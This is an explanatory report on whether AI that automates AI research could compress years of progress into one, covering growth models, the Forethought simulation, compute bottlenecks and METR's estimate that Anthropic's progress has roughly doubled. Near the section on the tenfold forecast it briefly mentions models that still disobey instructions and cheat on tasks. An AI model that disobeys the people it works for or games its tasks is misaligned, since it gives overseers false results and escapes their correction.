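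Researchers could also run larger experiments, training models with the methods of successive years at several fixed levels of compute, including levels close to those of frontier models. If the newer methods still performed much better at every level, software could drive progress without more hardware. If the gains appeared mainly at higher levels of compute, that would confirm the results of Gundlach and colleagues.

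The most informative sign in the dispute about a missing insight would be a new kind of AI that is clearly useful but still worse than language models. Christiano expects to see such a system before any new approach overtakes language models, while Byrnes expects the new approach to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. Not seeing one is poor evidence for Byrnes, because Christiano wouldn't expect to see one either if no new approach were close. If a language model founded a company and built it into a billion-dollar business without human help, Byrnes would lose his main reason for thinking that an insight is missing.

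## Could AI that does AI research compress several years of progress into one?

If AI systems took over AI research completely, they could plausibly make several years of progress in one year, even without more chips. Research would speed up immediately, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Whether the pace then kept rising would depend on how quickly improvements became harder to find, and estimates of that are too uncertain to tell. The best-known simulation gives about a 60% chance of three or more years of progress within one year. That figure assumes AI research is already fully automated, and it depends heavily on a guess about the initial speed-up.

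### The feedback loop

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × L^λ

A is the level of software, measured by how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. L is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

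Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k × L^λ / A^β

As software improves, A^β rises and growth slows, unless research effort rises too. While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring. After full automation, the company's chips do the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with c × A, where c is another constant, gives:

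growth rate = k × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Progress now speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1 and slows down if they are less than 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This matches λ/β when software and cumulative effort both grow at steady rates. They call the case where r is above 1 a software intelligence explosion, meaning that progress keeps accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware.

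They illustrate it with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easiest ideas have gone:

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

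Ideas get harder to find in both rows. In the first, the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers doubles, so r is about 0.6. In the second, the number of papers needed rises by half each time, so r is about 1.7. If the second pattern never changed, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Since that can't happen, r must eventually fall.

### Estimating the returns to research

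Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
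| Learning Atari and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a standard planning method | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They trust the image-recognition figure most, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there r could be above or below 1. The last figure is the roughest. It is the yearly improvement in a typical family of algorithms (28%) divided by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates (7%).

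Most of these estimates cover only efficiency. Software also makes models more capable, and techniques applied after the initial training multiply the gains from better training. Eth and Davidson think each of these effects could raise r by up to a factor of two, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers made the past gains while their supply of compute was growing rapidly, and the added compute may explain some of those gains. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips.

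Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then worked out a single median in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They started from image recognition and adjusted the figure in steps:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point, training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
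| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that need new methods | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is only slightly above 1, and without the doubling for capability it would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r using only the efficiency of running AI. They got 1 to 2 but left out the last three adjustments, which would reduce the range to 0.3 to 0.6. The case for r above 1 therefore depends largely on how many extra average researchers a more capable one is worth. For that figure, they drew on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

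### The Forethought simulation

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. The simulation has three main inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
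| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency gains left before software reaches its limits | 10^6-fold | 10^11-fold | 10^16-fold |

A fourth, less important input is how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel. It affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Davidson and Houlden also let r decline steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. They ran the model many times with random values for all four inputs and recorded the fastest year of progress in each run.

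| Progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These are years of total AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when compute was also growing. Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20%. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require either enormous efficiency gains or a completely new approach to AI.

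To estimate the chance that the same thing happens next year, a forecaster would have to multiply each of these figures by the probability that AI research becomes fully automated in time.

The speed-up required depends on the first input, software's share of past progress. If software and hardware each supplied half, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a year of ordinary software progress is worth half a year of AI progress, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant after the initial speed-up, and software has to improve at six times its past rate to fit this into one year. Ho and colleagues estimate that software supplied slightly more than half of past progress, which gives a multiple of 5.5. Under the equal split, if compute also kept growing at its usual rate, it would supply half a year of AI progress, and a fivefold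 software speed-up would be enough.

Davidson and Houlden assume that the initial speed-up is between 2 and 32, with each doubling in that range equally likely. This alone gives a 60% chance of at least a sixfold speed-up. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. These figures are close to the simulation's 57% and 18%, although this simpler calculation fixes r at 1 and ignores the limits of software. So the effects of high and low values of r roughly cancel out in the full simulation, and its headline figures follow mostly from the assumed range of initial speed-ups.

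For any particular company, however, the result depends heavily on r. With an eightfold speed-up and the median value of the fourth input, the first year would bring four years of progress if r stayed at 1, but only about 1.6 years if r stayed at 0.6. If r stayed at 1.2, software progress in the model would become infinite in about 11 months, so the simulation needs a limit.

### How much is guesswork?

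Forethought describes its results as significantly influenced by guesswork. Its estimate of the initial speed-up, for example, draws on a few sources that differ widely. Five AI researchers, when asked directly, gave answers equivalent to about a tenfold speed-up of software progress on average. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the average was 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Estimates taken from the research behind *AI 2027* ranged from 5 times, for AI as good as the best programmers, to 417 times, for AI that surpasses the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of these estimates.

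The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. AI training could then become about 10,000 times as efficient by matching human learning. They guess that a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold gain is possible, because AI can learn from far more material and isn't limited to the size of a human brain. No measured improvement in AI training comes close to these gains.

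In one test of the other assumptions, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of at least three years of progress in one was 59%, about the same as before, while the chance of ten or more rose from 17% to 32%. But because this version begins earlier, it starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, so the similar result is weak confirmation. Varying the assumptions also can't correct an error that all the versions share.

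Ege Erdil and a colleague have argued that an explosion in AI progress would not last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that gain would equal only about one year of progress at the recent rate.

### Would AI researchers run out of compute?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million new researchers would have to share the same chips. If research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, the extra researchers would mostly wait for their experiments to run.

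Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily a company can use more of one input in place of another. If σ is above 1, careful thinking can replace many experiments. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling that depends on the supply of compute. The table uses their formula, with compute fixed and the two inputs equally important at the start:

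| Increase in research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

At a σ of 0.5, even the 900-fold increase in labour at the start of the Forethought simulation would not quite double research effort. The simulation assumes a σ of 1, which halves r compared with a world in which compute for experiments doesn't matter, but under that assumption a shortage of compute can never stop progress completely.

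The condition for an explosion also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, so growth can keep speeding up only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because research would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

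Whitfill and Wu then measured the number of near-frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute, because each such experiment required more compute as frontier models grew. With this measure, σ was −0.10. Negative values make no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

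The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data can't show which is right, partly because there are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

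Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a model like GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But this doesn't help if useful experiments have to be at frontier scale. Better algorithms make experiments and frontier models more efficient by the same proportion, so a company can still run only as many frontier-scale experiments as before.

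Their other suggestions don't have this weakness. AI researchers could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop failed runs early and work on improvements that need little compute. They might also become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's loss this way, though forecasts of task scores are much less reliable. Human researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would work only about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That favours a σ well above zero, but it is only an opinion, and it concerns a much smaller cut in compute per researcher than sharing it among a million would involve.

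### Do training runs take too long?

Even a very good new training method doesn't produce a better AI researcher until someone trains a model with it, which can take months. If every run took three months, a company could train only four successive generations in a year.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. Suppose the first run takes three months and each later one takes two thirds as long as the last. Four runs would take a little over seven months, and even an endless series would take no more than nine.

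Davidson and Houlden accounted for training time in a second version of their simulation, in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The results hardly changed, with a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of at least ten. Training time is therefore a weak objection to several years of progress in one, provided that runs can keep getting shorter. It is a stronger objection to their 41% chance of three years of progress in four months, because the first run alone could take most of that time. A company would then need large gains from methods that don't require a new model, such as better tools around an existing one.

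### What if people still have to do some of the work?

All the calculations so far assume that AI can do every part of AI research. If people still have to do some of it, their share limits the speed-up, however fast AI does the rest. If people had to do 10% of the original work at their usual speed, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the other 90% instantly. For a sixfold speed-up, people could do no more than about 17% of the original work.

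The share of AI research that only people can do need not stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: it gets more AI research out of the same compute, and it lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. If each doubling of software halves the work left to people, the maximum speed-up doubles each time. But if the remaining tasks need judgement that AI gains only slowly, running more copies will soon stop helping. The analysis leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can't show that AI taking over more tasks would be enough on its own to compress several years of progress into one.

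AI may also get much better at improving only some parts of its own software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this could cause a short spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. For example, if two steps of training each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. Further improvements to that step could never raise the total gain above twofold, because the other step would still need as much compute as before.

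Such a spurt could also be narrow, because developers can train AI more easily on work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think progress in easily checked fields such as programming and mathematics is more likely to take off soon than progress in AI's broader abilities. They add that a narrow system might still discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from much less data.

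### Is the easy progress running out?

The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, but it is based on past research by people. AI systems might use up the easy improvements much faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems working alone on an algorithm often make quick gains and then stall. Earlier AI systems may also find many of the easy improvements before research is fully automated, leaving fewer for later systems.

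Progress could stay fast for a while even as it slows. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double the first time. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months, which they compare very roughly to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth would take less than five days.

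A fast year is therefore possible even if r is below 1, and isn't guaranteed if r is above 1. If the initial speed-up is only twofold, software progress only makes up for the lack of growth in compute, and the feedback loop takes time to add much.

### How strong is the loop today?

Companies don't have to wait for full automation to measure the feedback loop, since AI already does part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three numbers:

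loop strength = returns to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

If the result is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes the first number, r, equal to 1. For the last number, they estimate from Epoch AI's data that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the ECI, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The result therefore reaches 1 if each extra ECI point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

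The middle number is the least certain. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave almost no help in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

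Their conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would roughly double r if research effort still grew threefold:

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Loop strength if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | If it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and two corrections would lower all four figures. First, research effort has probably grown more than threefold recently, because OpenAI says it has greatly increased the compute that AI uses for its internal programming. Second, researchers' labour is only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the total, making researchers four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is 3% per ECI point, so the loop would have to become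 about five times as strong to reach the 15% threshold.

Ramez Naam, who argued that AI's progress on real tasks is falling behind the trend, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an intelligence explosion. The 9% and 15% of Cunningham and colleagues are less than a factor of two apart, which makes Naam's estimate look much more pessimistic, but most of the difference disappears when the calculation counts labour as a third of research.

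However, the loop could strengthen quickly. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point has been rising. If researchers' productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest rate would be 17%, above the threshold. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by measuring how each new model changes their research teams' output and publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

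A very fast year is also possible with a loop strength below 1. The acceleration would then fade without outside help, but companies keep adding staff and chips, and better models earn them the money to buy more. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.9 reflects all of these causes together.

### The estimate of a tenfold faster pace

The most prominent recent forecast comes from 22 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if nothing held it back. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

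A tenfold speed-up would be more than enough to compress three years of AI progress into one. If the pace rose by the same percentage every month until it was ten times as fast, the first 12 months would bring about 2.4 years of progress and the last 12 about 5.1. In the Forethought simulation, most of the speed-up instead comes at the start, when AI replaces the human researchers.

Chan and colleagues argue that a company with expert-level AI could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers on its existing compute, compared with the few thousand people who work on frontier models today. GovAI's summary of the paper describes the evidence as preliminary but suggests that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. The condition that nothing holds progress back is hard to meet. Exame lists several obstacles that the researchers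 name, including shortages of data and compute, training runs of three months or more, and models that still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks.

Eth and Davidson are both among the forecast's 22 signatories, so it is not independent support for the earlier work. The estimate also relies on historical data about AI progress, almost all of which so far come from research led by people with a growing supply of chips. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the point at which an explosion begins. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would have to become nearly twice as strong before an explosion could begin, or about five times as strong if researchers' labour is only a third of what research requires.

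## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it was before October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. The estimated size of the speed-up depends on a few unreleased models and on the earlier period used for comparison. The evidence that AI caused it is weaker, and Anthropic has kept most of that evidence secret.

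### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

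The investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data and did some of the analysis, according to extracts that thezvi quotes.

METR used the AECI to calculate an acceleration of 1.5 to 2.8 on well-specified tasks. Its overall range is wider, at 1.3 to 3, because the index may be misleading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement.

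Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose these removals and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies speed up too.

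Even the researchers at both organisations who saw the hidden evidence were unsure what much of it meant, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

### Measuring a change of pace

A simple test for acceleration fits a line with one bend to the scores:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time and t₀ is the breakpoint, the date of the bend. Before the breakpoint, the score rises by b points a year, and afterwards by b + c, so the acceleration is (b + c) / b. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 AECI points a year. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15.

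The calculated acceleration depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If Anthropic had previously been gaining 21 points a year, the same 29 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations possible. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

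The alternative methods that METR tried gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest estimate would mean that Anthropic has hardly accelerated. A 95% interval for a single method doesn't include the uncertainty about which method to use. It can also overstate the certainty of a change in trend if the analyst chose the breakpoint after seeing the data, because some stretch of a noisy record will usually look steeper than the rest.

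### Was Mythos a step or an acceleration?

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first Anthropic model to score clearly above the company's earlier trend. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon afterwards, it compared both models with a straight line fitted to the scores of eight earlier ones, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, while Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 above, within the normal margin of error.

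A lead of 5.8 points is worth about five months of progress at the old rate. But anyone who treats it as the start of an acceleration has to decide when the faster growth began:

| Assumed start of faster growth | Growth rate up to Mythos Preview | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, six months before | 25 points a year | 1.9 |
| Release of Opus 4.6, two months before | 48 points a year | 3.6 |

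Both rows describe the same model. The later breakpoint gives a much higher rate because it spreads the extra 5.8 points over a third of the time. In April, a forecaster could also have treated Mythos Preview as a one-time jump with no change in the rate.

Opus 4.7 was weak evidence for that last interpretation. This newer model was back near the old line, but it did not advance Anthropic's frontier, because Mythos Preview already scored higher. Researchers had also had little time to use Mythos Preview before Anthropic finished Opus 4.7, so any help from Mythos Preview would mostly have shown up in later models.

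METR had access to three of those later models before their release. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October. In its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7. Adding the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9.

Growing by 29 points in a year instead of 15 puts Anthropic about 14 points above its old trend. The jump at Mythos Preview accounts for only about 6 of those points, so either the rate of progress also rose or Anthropic made at least one more jump within a few months.

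The new models provide fewer independent data points than they seem to. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models on METR's chart and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. He also suspects that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos family. If so, its high score partly reflects a switch to a stronger family.

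He found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. From a baseline of 15 points a year, that growth would add about 25 points over the next year, which is close to the 29 points implied by METR's estimate of 1.9 times. If Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump and growth has continued at the earlier rate, Anthropic should gain 15 points.

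### What caused the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but growth at an unchanged rate should add about the same number of points each year. Some other source of progress must then have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9. If compute and software each supplied half of the earlier progress, software progress must have become (1.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2.8, times as fast. That is well below the fivefold software speed-up needed for three years of overall progress in one.

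METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez summarises the reasoning that METR could make public: a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted.

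The blogger nostalgebraist finds, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 acceleration in the public ECI came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models did not speed up then. Anthropic's growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public scores without the AECI or any unreleased models. He suggests that large-scale reasoning training could explain both accelerations, and that Anthropic perhaps got the benefit a year after OpenAI.

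On this account, neither company has sped up twice. OpenAI's acceleration came before AI agents were good enough to explain it, and it lasted, so a new training method can raise the rate of progress for a long time. This weakens METR's argument that the acceleration's persistence is evidence of AI's role. It doesn't rule out AI, because METR also relied on evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see.

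If Anthropic is only benefiting from a late switch to reasoning training, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, its scores should start rising even faster, and OpenAI's should speed up a second time.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which Naam thinks explains much of the acceleration in its public models. That explanation is less convincing once a company takes the lead, and Rodriguez describes the three unreleased models as better than any the public has seen.

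Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's, which rules out only faster growth in training compute. Besides training compute, Anthropic pays for staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. If it buys more work from those agents, an economist can count the spending as an input, and METR can count the results as a contribution from AI.

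### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers. Even if the answers were right, making each researcher 12 times as productive would speed up the whole company by less, perhaps only roughly doubling its progress. If researchers' labour accounts for a third of the input to research, as in the earlier calculation of the feedback loop's strength, the gain would multiply research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

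There are also good reasons to doubt the individual figures. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People can also badly misjudge such gains. In METR's own trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. Newer data in a progress report from METR (2026) suggest a speed-up, but METR no longer considers the trial's method reliable.

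Other technical workers give far lower estimates than Anthropic's staff. METR's *Featured Research* summarises an early 2026 survey in which 349 of them reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that even these gains are that large. The gap may partly reflect Anthropic's better models, but the two groups also did different jobs and answered different questions.

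Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a precise meaning to an earlier claim by Anthropic's staff of a fourfold productivity gain. If the claim were true, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. According to the post, a gain this large is very unlikely. If it were real, the post's median forecast for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3.

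Counting code avoids some of the problems with opinions. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks the figure still implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he tried. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

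A simple formula shows how much the assumption about quality matters. Suppose code and other work contribute equally to research, so output is proportional to √(code × other work). With other work unchanged, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or 2.8. If only half of the code is useful, the useful amount has grown fourfold and output has doubled. If only a quarter is useful, output has grown by a factor of 1.4.

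### Anthropic's own estimates

Before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Brinsa (2026). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

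METR reviewed both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private one. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The published estimates are closer together than this dispute suggests:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
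| Anthropic, public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR, from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, documentation for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The range from 1.5 to 2.8 around METR's main estimate contains almost all of these figures, so the data can't show whether Anthropic is just above or below two. This matters because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to that threshold. By the time AI doubles the pace of progress, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development.

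Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, sets out two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

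Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, believes that Anthropic has already met both conditions. In a document filed before its planned public share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On METR's figures, AI alone contributes a speed-up of only about 1.7 times, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends partly on whether AI must account for the whole doubling. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy.

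### Sixteen-minute tasks

AI appears much less capable in records of everyday work than in the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data on tasks that AI performed inside OpenAI and Google. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for impossible or ambiguous requests and faults in the AI's tools.

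He then used ECI scores to estimate the corresponding horizons on METR's tests. They were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Part of the difference arises because METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, the METR horizons would still be about three and four times as long.

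A 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, doesn't contradict METR's finding about the pace of progress. If task lengths doubled equally often on benchmarks and in real work, the gap would stay the same size, and an acceleration on one would also appear on the other. The slow growth in real task length at OpenAI from June to October is a more serious challenge to the finding, and Naam takes it as a sign that the gap is widening.

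That slow growth may partly reflect a change in what people ask AI to do. As models improve, researchers may give them vaguer or harder tasks of the same length, which would lower the success rate even though the models had become more useful. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid this problem. Both findings could also be correct, since METR claims a doubling only on well-specified tasks at Anthropic.

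AI can also speed up research considerably without completing long tasks alone. Suppose a researcher gives AI a series of tasks that would each take the researcher 16 minutes, spends 4 minutes explaining and checking each one, and redoes the 20% that fail. Each task then takes the researcher an average of 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2 minutes, so the work goes about 2.2 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. But researchers can get this speedup only where they can divide their work into short tasks that they can check quickly.

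### Other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the public evidence for a similar acceleration elsewhere is weak. The frontier on the public ECI has stayed near the trend that began with reasoning models in 2024. OpenAI and Google also have capable coding agents, so their models should be improving faster too if such agents were enough to double the pace of progress.

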